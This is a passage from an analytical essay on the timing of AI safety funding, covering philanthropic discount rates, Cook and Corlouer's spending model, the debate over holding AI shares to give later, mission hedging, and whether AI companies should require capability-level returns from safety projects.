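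*Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* proposes another method, which uses market returns to estimate how heavily ordinary investors discount the future, then adjusts for the ways philanthropists differ from them. This replaces several guesses with one observable number. The method is much less useful for AI risk because investors have little to gain from pricing in extinction.

### The share of a fund to spend each year

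Under the simple rule, a foundation should spend either everything or nothing. That is poor advice for a large funder, which would run out of good projects if it spent its whole fund in one year. Suppose instead that an extra dollar does less good as the year's spending rises, just as an extra dollar benefits people less as they grow richer. The parameter η again measures how fast the benefit falls.

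Now take a foundation that is the only funder of its cause. Its investments earn a constant return r, and δ stands for its whole philanthropic discount rate, not just pure time preference. If it spends c₀ this year, the last dollar does c₀^(−η) of good. Invested until year t, that dollar becomes e^(rt) dollars, each of which does e^(−δt) · c_t^(−η) of good. On the best plan the two uses do equal good, since otherwise the foundation could gain by moving a dollar from one year to the other:

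c₀^(−η) = e^((r − δ)t) · c_t^(−η)

Solving for c_t shows that spending should grow at a rate of (r − δ)/η a year. If the foundation spends a constant share s of its fund, the fund grows at r − s, and spending grows at the same rate. Setting r − s equal to (r − δ)/η gives

s = (δ + (η − 1)r) / η

Dickens takes this formula from Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, and the underlying result is Ramsey's. With δ at 5 percent, the foundation should spend these shares of its fund each year:

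| Return on investments | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 7% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 9% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| 15% | Nothing yet | 5% | 10% |

A higher return gives the foundation a reason to wait, because each dollar it holds back buys more later. But the foundation will also be richer later and will already have funded the best projects, so an extra dollar will do less good then. At an η of 1, these two effects cancel and the foundation should spend 5 percent whatever its investments earn.

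A better investment is a reason to spend faster if η is 2, because the second effect is then stronger. If η is 0.5, the first effect is stronger, and a better investment is a reason to spend more slowly. In this case, once the return reaches 10 percent, the foundation can always do better by waiting another year, so the formula gives no sensible answer. In practice, returns that high would not last.

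A high return on the alternative is therefore not enough reason for a large donor to wait. The argument that safety donors should hold on to their money because AI shares will rise sharply works only if those donors will still have good uses for much larger sums.

The simple rule works better for a small donor. Someone with $10,000 hardly affects how much the world spends on AI safety in any year, so their giving does not run into diminishing returns. They should give now if they think the field is spending too slowly, and save if they think it is spending too fast.

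### Patient donors among impatient ones

Trammell has made the best-known case for saving. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that US shares had returned over 7 percent a year for a century. At that rate a dollar grows nearly 870-fold in a hundred years, so a dollar given now would have to do more good than about $870 given a century later. Later donors will probably also know more about how to do good, and may at some point have better chances to influence the future.

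He compared the patient donor to someone buying land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 percent of the land's full price, so a buyer who cares only about what happens after the lease ends can buy the land from then on for the remaining 10 percent or so.

Other donors' behaviour strengthens the argument. Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) models several funders who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the patient funders give nothing at first and the impatient ones give nothing later.

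Suppose two donors have $50 million each and earn 5 percent a year, with η at 1. The impatient donor has a discount rate of 10 percent and spends $5 million in the first year. The patient donor has a discount rate of 1 percent, so wants their combined spending to be only $1 million. The impatient donor is already spending more than that, so the patient donor should give nothing that year.

If the impatient donor keeps spending 10 percent of what is left, the patient donor should start giving after about 22 years. By then the patient donor has $150 million and the impatient one has $17 million.

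An impatient donor who expects someone else to pay for the later years has even less reason to save. Trammell calls this the impatient donor's first-mover advantage. He also finds that when a patient donor has only a tiny share of the total funding, they gain enormously by acting on their own discount rate instead of copying the other donors. The others spend almost all their money in the near future, so the patient donor's savings are worth most in later years, which hardly anyone else has planned to fund.

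Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people now and letting them invest it in an index fund at 7 percent. If saving for a century were the best use of the money, the recipients could do it themselves. This is a good argument against saving money that a donor would otherwise hand out as cash. It is weaker against saving for AI safety research, which benefits everyone and which no recipient would pay for alone.

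In Trammell's model, a donor can care about the distant future and still be impatient. Someone who values people in 2526 as much as people today, but expects AI to make money useless within a few years, has a very high philanthropic discount rate. If other funders are saving for AI in the 2040s, this donor is less patient than they are, and should spend early and leave later spending to them.

Trammell's test for when to stop waiting also seems to favour spending on AI safety. In 2020 he advised patient donors not to spend on Covid-19, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were already willing to pay for relief. He thought they should save for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. Human extinction caused by AI would be permanent, and governments spend very little to prevent it.

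### An unknown deadline

Cook and Corlouer (2022) built the most detailed model of this decision in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, one funder controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for AI safety, and wants to maximise the chance that the arrival of transformative AI (which they call artificial general intelligence, or AGI) goes well. Each year the funder can spend on research, which covers knowledge, skilled people and safe models, or on influence over the companies and governments that shape AI.

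The model tracks stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I). With their best-guess inputs, these change at the rates

dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c · x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

where x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars. The exponents mean that doubling research spending adds only 23 percent more research that year, and doubling influence spending adds only 15 percent more influence. Research loses 3 percent of its value a year as AI systems change. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years, and c falls over time as more groups compete for it. Influence also makes further influence cheaper, for instance because people come to trust the funder.

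Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S, in which each can partly replace the other. If AI arrives in year t, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. Early spending barely raises the chance, later spending raises it quickly, and eventually little is left to gain. S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50 percent chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. A little more preparedness raises the chance of success about 6.5 times as much when that chance is 50 percent as when it is 4 percent.

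The funder then chooses a spending schedule to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AI arrives at time t, and d is a discount rate of 2 percent a year for other catastrophes and anything else that could make the work irrelevant. The arrival of AI is already in p(t), so it does not belong in d. The fund starts at $4 billion and grows at 20 percent a year, slowing to 8.5 percent over a decade. Growth that fast reflects new donors joining as well as investment returns.

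The best yearly spending over 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund, was roughly:

| Chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Even odds of AI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different passages for the last two hard cases. They estimate that actual spending at the time was no more than 3 percent a year, below every figure in the table.

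A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AI is coming soon, but slower if it is probably decades away. In the second case, additional spending achieves little at first, and the funder has time to save up to reach the level where it achieves more. A poorer funder saves for the same reason, while one with ten times the money spends a much larger share of it straight away.

The best spending rate was also lower when the fund grew more slowly. High expected growth was therefore a reason to spend more now, even though it made waiting more profitable.

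The best schedule raised the expected chance of success compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year. The gain ranged from 1.6 percent in the hard case with a median of 2050 to 39 percent in the medium case with a median of 2030. These gains are relative, so a 39 percent gain would raise a 30 percent chance to about 42 percent. Starting with 50 percent more money would raise the chance by about 22 percent.

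### How far to trust the model

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook described spending at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". When Cook later drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges, the best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6 percent a year. When the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These rates are still higher than what funders were spending but far below 35 percent, and Cook used few random draws to get them.

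The highest spending rates also look hard to carry out. Spending 35 percent of $4 billion would have meant $1.4 billion in the first year, or $3.5 million for each of the roughly 400 people then working on AI alignment. In the model, more spending always helps at least a little, but a sudden, large increase in funding could attract people who care mainly about the money, or damage the field's reputation.

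The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness, especially if AI is a long way off. Spending in the model cannot delay the arrival of AI, although some donors fund policy work for that purpose.

A separate problem affects the model's optional "fire alarm", a short period when the funder knows that AI is about to arrive and can spend some of the remaining money on last-minute work. The expected chance of success rose by 36 percent with a six-month alarm in which the funder could spend 10 percent of the fund, and by 56 percent with a year-long alarm and 20 percent of the fund. Surprisingly, the prospect of an alarm also made it best to spend more beforehand.

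Trammell noticed that these results depend on the units of money. Cook and Corlouer assumed that research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 during it. Take $100 million and, leaving aside everything else in the model, compare the research it produces in each period:

| Unit of money | Before the alarm | During the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.5 |
| Millions of dollars | 4.0 | 1.3 |
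| Billions of dollars | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The choice of unit should not change the answer, but counting in dollars makes the money 100 times as productive before the alarm as during it, while counting in billions makes it more productive during the alarm. Cook accepted the criticism and suggested using the same exponent in both periods, with a multiplier to make last-minute work more or less productive.

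The table of 5 to 35 percent assumes no alarm, so this flaw does not affect it. The random-input version included an alarm but used the same returns before and during it. Trammell thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. He also questioned the assumption of a single funder, since real donors and AI companies respond to one another. But he thought the general approach was right for anyone who could direct the whole AI safety budget.

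### A simpler rule for uncertain timelines

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) offers a much simpler model for an individual with a donor-advised fund. It assumes that money stops mattering after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world, and that the donor wants to give an equal amount every year until then. If the donor knew the singularity was five years away, they would give 20 percent of their starting wealth each year, or 10 percent if it was ten years away.

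A donor who thinks the two dates are equally likely puts half the money into each plan. They give 15 percent a year for the first five years, then 5 percent a year for the next five if the singularity has not happened. Dickens applies the same idea to a continuous range of dates, using two probability distributions.

Averaging the two plans is easy and only slightly worse than the best response to the uncertainty. With η at 1 and no investment returns, the best response is to give 13.3 percent of the fund a year for five years and then 6.7 percent a year. If the singularity comes at the five-year mark, a donor who averaged the plans will have given away 75 percent of the fund and wasted the 25 percent kept in case AI took longer.

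Unlike Cook and Corlouer's model, this one does not include research, influence or an S-shaped curve, so it cannot show whether a given sum would make a catastrophe less likely, or whether saving up for a larger effort would work better. But it needs only a forecast of when AI will arrive, and in both models the best spending rate is higher when AI will probably arrive soon.

### What current inputs would change

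The numbers Cook and Corlouer used are now badly out of date. In 2022, their short-timeline scenario put the median arrival of transformative AI at 2030, then eight years away. Many forecasters now expect it around 2030 or sooner.

The model's budget is also wrong, because more than half of the wealth it included belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. In the model, a smaller fund gives donors a reason to save until they can pay for a larger effort, but a close deadline leaves them little time to do that.

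Influence has probably become more expensive. One analysis assumed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60 percent as much influence as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2 percent as much. AI companies have grown enormously since then, and many more groups now want to influence them. But the AI safety field also employs more people now, so it can use more money without wasting it.

Cook hoped to publish an update that assumed less funding and shorter timelines, but nobody seems to have rerun the model with current inputs. The share formula roughly shows how much the date matters. The table below assumes a return of 7 percent, value drift of 0.5 percent a year and a constant yearly chance that AI makes money useless.

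| Even odds that money is useless within | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | Nothing yet | 3% | 5% |
| 10 years | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| 4 years | 29% | 18% | 12% |

With 25 years to go, how much a donor should spend each year depends heavily on how quickly returns to giving diminish, and a donor could reasonably save everything. If only four years remain, even the most cautious estimate is that a donor should spend 12 percent a year, about four times the rate at which Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending in 2022.

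These shares would fall if donations could still do a lot of good after AI transforms the economy, a possibility that Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* takes seriously. They would rise if the best safety projects had to start several years before AI arrives, because money spent in the final year would come too late.

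## Whether donors should hold AI shares and give later

AI investors would consider a return of 7 percent low. In July 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, both of the research organisation Forethought, discussed whether philanthropists should save their money for the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes far faster. According to Forethought, they thought that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to multiply, plausibly by 10 to 100 times, and that the market did not seem to have priced this in. They also said that donors need not spend everything before advanced AI arrives.

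On this view, the return on AI companies is the opportunity cost of giving today, and a large donor should keep most of their money to give later. MacAskill suggested in a draft that such a donor might give 5 percent of their current budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August reply from Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, puts the figure at 30 to 50 percent. For a donor with $1 billion, the two recommendations differ by at least $250 million. Spread evenly, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5 percent of the fund a year and Manifund's is 9 to 15 percent. The spending-share formula gives roughly Manifund's rate if money will probably become useless within four to ten years.

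### Why money might do more good later

A tenfold return over four years is 78 percent a year. A donor who expects a tenfold return by 2030 should give now only if a dollar then will do less than a tenth as much good as a dollar today. This can easily happen in Cook and Corlouer's model, because spending achieves nothing once AI has arrived. MacAskill and Davidson, by contrast, think donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion.

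Their main reason is that charities could grow without having to find, hire and train people if AI could fully replace human workers. Donors could then direct AI researchers to biodefence, information security or interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and to neglected fields such as population ethics. Prices would shift as cognitive work became cheaper, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while. Donors might also need to prevent superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice from being available only to a small elite.

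Staff shortages seem to hold back safety funders. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), once wrote that a lack of grantmakers had limited its technical AI safety grants too much. He had also been somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its work in those fields still names staff time as the main constraint.

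AI work is also getting cheaper quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, AI work that costs $1 million now would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

A whole project would not get cheaper that fast. Suppose AI can do 70 percent of a project, measured by today's cost, while the other 30 percent goes on laboratory experiments and meetings with officials, whose price stays the same. The project would cost 35 percent of today's price after one year and 30 percent after two. Most of the saving comes in the first year, and further waiting can never bring the cost below 30 percent. MacAskill has a similar worry about the whole argument, which is that learning to give away very large sums well might require a series of real-world trials, each building on the last,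 that no amount of AI labour could speed up.

Manifund objects that donors who wait for AI to run their foundations would give up human control. The objection seems right for money meant to prevent an AI takeover. A donor can safely hand alignment research to an AI system only if that system is already trustworthy, and the money was meant to make it trustworthy. Safety work may also have to compete with AI companies that use the same cheap AI labour to make their models more capable.

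The objection is weaker for donors with other goals. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor discuss problems that would remain even if humanity avoided a takeover, and how donors might spend money after superintelligence exists. A donor who mainly wants to improve a future in which humanity has survived loses less by waiting than one who mainly wants humanity to survive, whose money could arrive too late.

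### When other donors own the same shares

Manifund's main argument is that philanthropic funding will grow faster than AI investments. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all funding for a cause, but waits until the money has grown tenfold. Other donors who could have given $100 billion a year also held AI shares, so by then they can give $1 trillion a year. The donor's $10 billion is then about 1 percent of the total. If influence depends on a donor's share of the funding, giving this year would have achieved 50 times as much.

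The tenfold return does not affect this result. Without it, the donor would give $1 billion and others would give $100 billion, so the donor would still provide about 1 percent of the total. When all donors own the same shares, their money grows at the same rate, and each donor's fraction of the total stays the same. The donor's fraction falls from a half to a hundredth only because new donors start giving.

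Manifund's assumption about influence is a strong one, since it means that a donor gains nothing when everyone has more to spend. A more general rule lets the good done by an extra dollar fall at a rate η as total giving rises. If the donor's money grows G-fold and total yearly giving grows T-fold, the later gift does

G / T^η

times as much good as the same fund would do now. With a tenfold return, this gives:

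| Growth in total giving | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10-fold, because all donors hold the same shares | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 30-fold, because new donors also triple the total | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 500-fold, as in Manifund's example | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Manifund's $100 billion a year seems far too high for AI safety alone. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a charitable fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Giving $100 billion a year would use up both within about two and a half years, and both have many purposes besides safety. Tripling the total is more plausible. With a tripling, waiting is better than giving now if η is 0.5 and worse if η is 1,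 but nobody has measured η for AI safety.

The right value probably differs between kinds of work. In elections and lobbying, a donor competes with other spenders, including AI investors who oppose regulation and whose wealth also grows when AI shares rise, so the donor's fraction of total spending is a reasonable measure of their influence. In research, useful results don't cancel each other out, so extra money loses its value more slowly, at least until the field runs out of capable people.

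Jeff Kaufman, who has long written about his own giving, argued in late 2025 that people should consider giving before the new AI wealth arrives. Many Anthropic employees share the outlook of effective altruism and might soon have a lot of money to give, so a donor with similar priorities could expect a donation to do much more good before those employees start giving. If yearly funding for a cause rises from $1 billion to $4 billion over two years and η is 1, money invested for those two years must quadruple to do as much good as giving it now, which takes a return of 100 percent a year. If η is 0.5, it must double, which takes 41 percent a year.

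MacAskill and Davidson accept that crowding by new money is a reason to doubt the case for waiting. They also cite the possibility that a richer world will offer donors worse opportunities, and the risk of value drift during a long wait. A donor could limit the drift by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution, but would then find it harder to correct a mistake. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, whose giving does not run into diminishing returns.

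### Organisations take years to grow

Donors who give later need organizations that can use the money well. Suppose a research group starts in 2026 with $2 million and can double its spending each year without waste. In 2030 it can use $32 million. If donors wait until 2028 to start it, it can use only $8 million in 2030, however much they offer. By saving $6 million in the first two years, they lose the chance to spend an extra $24 million well in 2030.

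Coefficient Giving considers money its grantees receive today worth more than money that arrives in two years, because organisations need time to expand, hire and plan. Manifund adds that new groups also need time to work out what to do and to earn trust.

MacAskill agrees with much of this. He divides a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing to give more later, and spending now in ways that make later giving larger, faster or more effective. He thinks the last option will often be best. Manifund replies that this option hardly differs from ordinary giving, since most grants to a young organisation also prepare it to use more money later. If Manifund is right, MacAskill's reasoning supports spending much more than 5 percent.

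Donors also learn which projects work by funding them. Suppose a donor with $100 million is choosing between ten kinds of safety work. Two do three units of good per million dollars and the other eight do half a unit, but nobody knows which are which. Spreading all the money evenly achieves 100 units. If the donor first spreads $10 million evenly and learns which two are best, the other $90 million can go to those two, for a total of 280 units. A donor who waits gets this benefit only if someone else pays for the trials.

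Manifund thinks donors rarely move well from small gifts to huge ones quickly, and mentions the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic exception. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that a rush of money could attract grifters. This danger is greatest if donors save for years and then try to give away most of their money within a few months.

The two sides also disagree about how much good donations can do today. MacAskill put current opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund answered that campaigns would spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections alone, and that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. The election figure is weak evidence because, although politics can absorb a great deal of money, extra spending may change few results when opposing campaigns already have plenty.

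### What AI shares have returned

Anthropic's early investors have made large gains. The company raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, and Fortune (2026) put its value at $965 billion in June 2026. It listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026), about 21 times its March 2025 valuation.

Shareholders gained somewhat less than that, because a company's total value also rises when it sells new shares for cash. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the listing alone. News outlets also seem to count its shares differently. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) gives an opening value consistent with Bhuiyan's figure, while CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day. The shares were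 worth about $1.7 trillion at the close by CBS News' count.

A donor deciding today can't earn any of this past return. Even on the first day of trading, returns depended on when investors bought. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that investors who bought at the offer price of $83 made 17 percent by the close, when the shares stood at just over $97. Investors who bought when trading opened paid $111.50, a price that already reflected the good news, and lost 13 percent.

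Another tenfold rise would make Anthropic worth $13 trillion, and a hundredfold rise would make it worth $130 trillion, roughly what the world now produces in a year. A hundredfold rise could happen if AI made the world economy many times larger and Anthropic kept a large part of the gains. That would take much more than continued good progress, which investors have already priced in.

MacAskill and Davidson describe returns of 10 to 100 times as plausible, but a plausible return isn't necessarily likely. Suppose AI shares have a 10 percent chance of rising a hundredfold, a 20 percent chance of rising tenfold and a 70 percent chance of losing half their value. They rise about 12-fold on average, although they will probably fall. Four-fifths of that average comes from the hundredfold case, in which every other donor with AI shares is also a hundred times richer. If η is 1 and all donors hold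 the same shares, the fund does no more good in the hundredfold case than it would today, so the 12-fold average is not a reason to wait.

Investors can lose heavily even while AI advances quickly, as happened at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fund reportedly gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. It then lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter, according to an investor letter that the Wall Street Journal first reported. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) notes that the fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September.

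An investor with $100 in the fund at New Year had $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at the start of July, after seeing the first-half gain, had $35 left by then and would need a gain of 186 percent to break even. In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, the columnist Brown (2026) treated the earlier profit as a sign of danger, since no portfolio can compound at such a rate for long.

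Debt explains much of the loss. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, for Fortune, that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. With that much debt, a 20 to 25 percent fall in the value of its holdings would wipe out its capital, and some AI-related shares fell by 30 percent in July. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its listed shares at more than 10 percent below their market value. It lost 67 percent in July alone, and the market recovered soon afterwards.

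A donor who owned the same shares without borrowing would have lost perhaps 30 percent on the worst of them and could have kept them. The fund's result therefore shows the danger of borrowing more than the return on AI shares. But a foundation that has promised grants in a particular month may also have to sell when prices are low. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that AI shares fell again in October, after the period the fund's figures cover.

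### Owning what pays off when the danger grows

A donor might want AI shares even if they earn no more than other investments on average. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued that a foundation can do more good by mission hedging, which means investing in the companies whose activities it opposes. If those companies thrive, the problem gets worse, but the foundation has more money to fight it.

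Suppose AI will advance either quickly or slowly, with even odds, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if it advances quickly. A donor has $100. In a broad fund it grows to $150 either way. In AI shares it grows to $250 if AI advances quickly and shrinks to $50 if it advances slowly, which is also $150 on average. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, the AI shares do a third more good on average than the broad fund, as much as if the fund had grown to $200.

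Diminishing returns weaken the case for putting everything into AI shares. The table shows the size of a broad fund that would do as much good as each choice, where η now describes how fast the value of the donor's own spending falls:

| | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the broad fund | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Half in AI shares | $175 | $168 | $160 |
| All in AI shares | $200 | $167 | $125 |

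At an η of 2, a donor who owns only AI shares does worse than one who owns none, because $50 is too little to have if AI advances slowly. Holding half in AI shares does better than holding only the broad fund in every column.

The case for holding AI shares as a hedge can reverse when other donors hold them too. If they all do, the cause has five times as much money when AI advances quickly as when it advances slowly. With η at 1 for the whole field, the extra money makes each dollar a fifth as useful, while the greater danger makes it three times as useful, so a dollar does only 60 percent as much good in the fast case as in the slow one. A donor among many Anthropic shareholders should therefore prefer investments that pay off when AI companies underperform, so that safety groups still have a funder then.

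Share prices also follow profits, which don't always rise and fall with the danger from AI. In July 2026, AI shares fell because traders worried about heavy spending on infrastructure without clear returns, not because AI had become safer. A dangerous system could also come from a company whose shares the donor does not own, or arrive too suddenly for anyone to sell shares and spend the money.

The usual objection to mission hedging is that it funds the companies creating the risk. Buying shares on the stock market pays the previous owner and gives the company nothing directly, though the extra demand can raise the price slightly and make it easier for the company to sell new shares later. Buying newly issued shares does fund the company, but $10 million would have been only about 0.01 percent of what Anthropic raised in its listing. The same amount is up to 1 percent of what Coefficient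 Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The direct harm therefore looks small for most donors, but it could be much larger for a billionaire who backs an AI company early, when few others will.

The effect of holding AI shares on a donor's judgement may matter more. Someone with most of their wealth in AI shares loses money if a government slows AI development, and may find reasons to oppose a rule they would otherwise support. Groups that test AI models or campaign for regulation may also have to refuse the donor's money to protect their independence. Selling the shares before making grants in those areas would reduce both problems but end the hedge.

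### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest established funder, chose to spend faster. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving offers two main reasons. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The second, which is close to Manifund's argument about seeding organisations, is that a wave of new philanthropic money may follow, and it wants organisations to be ready to use that money well. It does not conclude that, because others will soon pay, it should hold back.

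Coefficient Giving's new grants include $160 million for alignment research at Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, and took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety.

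MacAskill's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in good opportunities looks low, because one funder expects to pass $1 billion while turning down many proposals. But commitments show only that grantmakers found projects they liked, and many of the grants are too new for anyone to know what they have achieved.

The owners of AI companies have mostly promised to give money later. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and roughly half of its employees take part in its donation-matching schemes. In October 2026 the company announced its Public Benefit Fund, which will receive 5 percent of its shares. At the value Bhuiyan reported for the first day of trading, that stake would be worth $65 billion. As long as the fund keeps the shares, the amount it can give will rise and fall with the company's value, as in MacAskill and Davidson's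 strategy.

Independent safety groups may see little of that money. Olson reports that Anthropic will keep much of its public-benefit work, including AI safety research, inside the company, and that Anthropic names the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund. The fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. A donor who supports outside safety research or campaigns for regulation can therefore expect less crowding from this fund than its size suggests.

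## Whether capability returns should set the bar inside AI companies

An AI company that expects to earn 40 percent a year by making its models more capable could require the same return from everything else it funds. A safety project costing $100 million would then have to bring in $140 million within a year. Some safety work can do that, because customers pay more for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality. For many kinds of accident, competition should produce plenty of safety work without any special rule. But the same paper argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks. A project whose only effect is to make human extinction slightly less likely would earn a company almost nothing.

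### The case for a single bar

Computing power and skilled researchers are equally scarce. According to Gan, Anthropic says that demand for computing power has historically exceeded what the company had. A company that exempts safety work from competing for these resources may fund poor projects simply because they are labeled "safety".

Capability work can also make safety work easier. A stronger model can run more experiments and check more of another model's behaviour, so a company might achieve more safety by building the stronger model first. Like Nordhaus's invest-first policy, this plan fails if the catastrophe comes before the company turns to safety.

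A further argument is that delay can be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that already has risky technology. Suppose that the yearly hazard h depends only on the level of technology A, and that society passes through each level at speed v. The total hazard is

X = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

and the chance of surviving it is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves X. If a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, spending 20 years in it gives an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, while spending 10 years gives about 10 percent. A society that stops there for good will eventually suffer the catastrophe.

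Growth has a second benefit in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high".

Some of the danger may come from developing a technology rather than having it, as when a company trains a model whose behaviour nobody can predict. If the hazard rises in proportion to speed, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time it lasts, so the total risk stays the same. If the hazard rises with the square of speed, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress has an ambiguous effect on risk when development itself is dangerous.

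It also matters whether safety improves with technology or with time. Suppose a dangerous stage lasts ten years whenever it begins. The risk of catastrophe in that stage would be 2 percent a year today, but safety research halves it every five years. Entering the stage now gives about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and entering it five years later gives about 5 percent, so in this case the delay is worthwhile.

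The result does little to justify a company moving chips from safety to capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) stated it for a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up safety technology along with everything else. Their argument about wealth also assumes society chooses its safety policy well, and today's tiny spending on AI safety suggests it does not.

### A 40 percent return that costs society more than it earns

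Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a new training method and earns $1.4 billion from it a year later. Customers gain another $600 million, because the better model is worth more to them than they pay. The method also adds one in a million to the chance that AI kills everyone that year. At $10 million per life, the added chance costs the 340 million Americans $3.4 billion. If the company is worth $1.3 trillion, it stands to lose $1.3 million in expectation.

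| | To the company | To Americans as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the project | −$1,000 million | −$1,000 million |
| What customers pay | +$1,400 million | +$1,400 million |
| Extra value to customers | None | +$600 million |
| Added chance of catastrophe | −$1.3 million | −$3,400 million |
| Net gain | +$399 million | −$2,400 million |
| Return | 40% | −240% |

The project is worthwhile for Americans only if it adds less than about one in 3.4 million to the risk. Counting people in other countries would lower that limit.

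The same calculation works in reverse for safety. A $100 million project that lowers the risk by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion to Americans, but the company gets back only $1.3 million. No reasonable discount rate can close that gap, because almost all of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

Using the company's hurdle rate as a discount rate can make a harmful capability project look beneficial. If the catastrophe would come after ten years, the project loses Americans $859 million at a 7 percent discount rate, but appears to gain them $311 million at 40 percent. Discounting at the higher rate assumes that invested profits could later repair extinction.

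The weak point in this example is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure, though it isn't obviously too high. If companies invest $800 billion a year for five years and the whole effort carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, each $1 billion adds an average risk of about 12 in a million. A single project may add much less than the average, particularly if a rival would do the same work a few months later, and some capability projects might lower the risk. A company that applies a 40 percent bar without considering how a project changes the risk is in effect assuming that the project adds none.

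### Who should give up the computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan avoids putting a price on catastrophe by having a regulator decide how much customers may lose and how long progress may be delayed, then minimize the risk within those limits.

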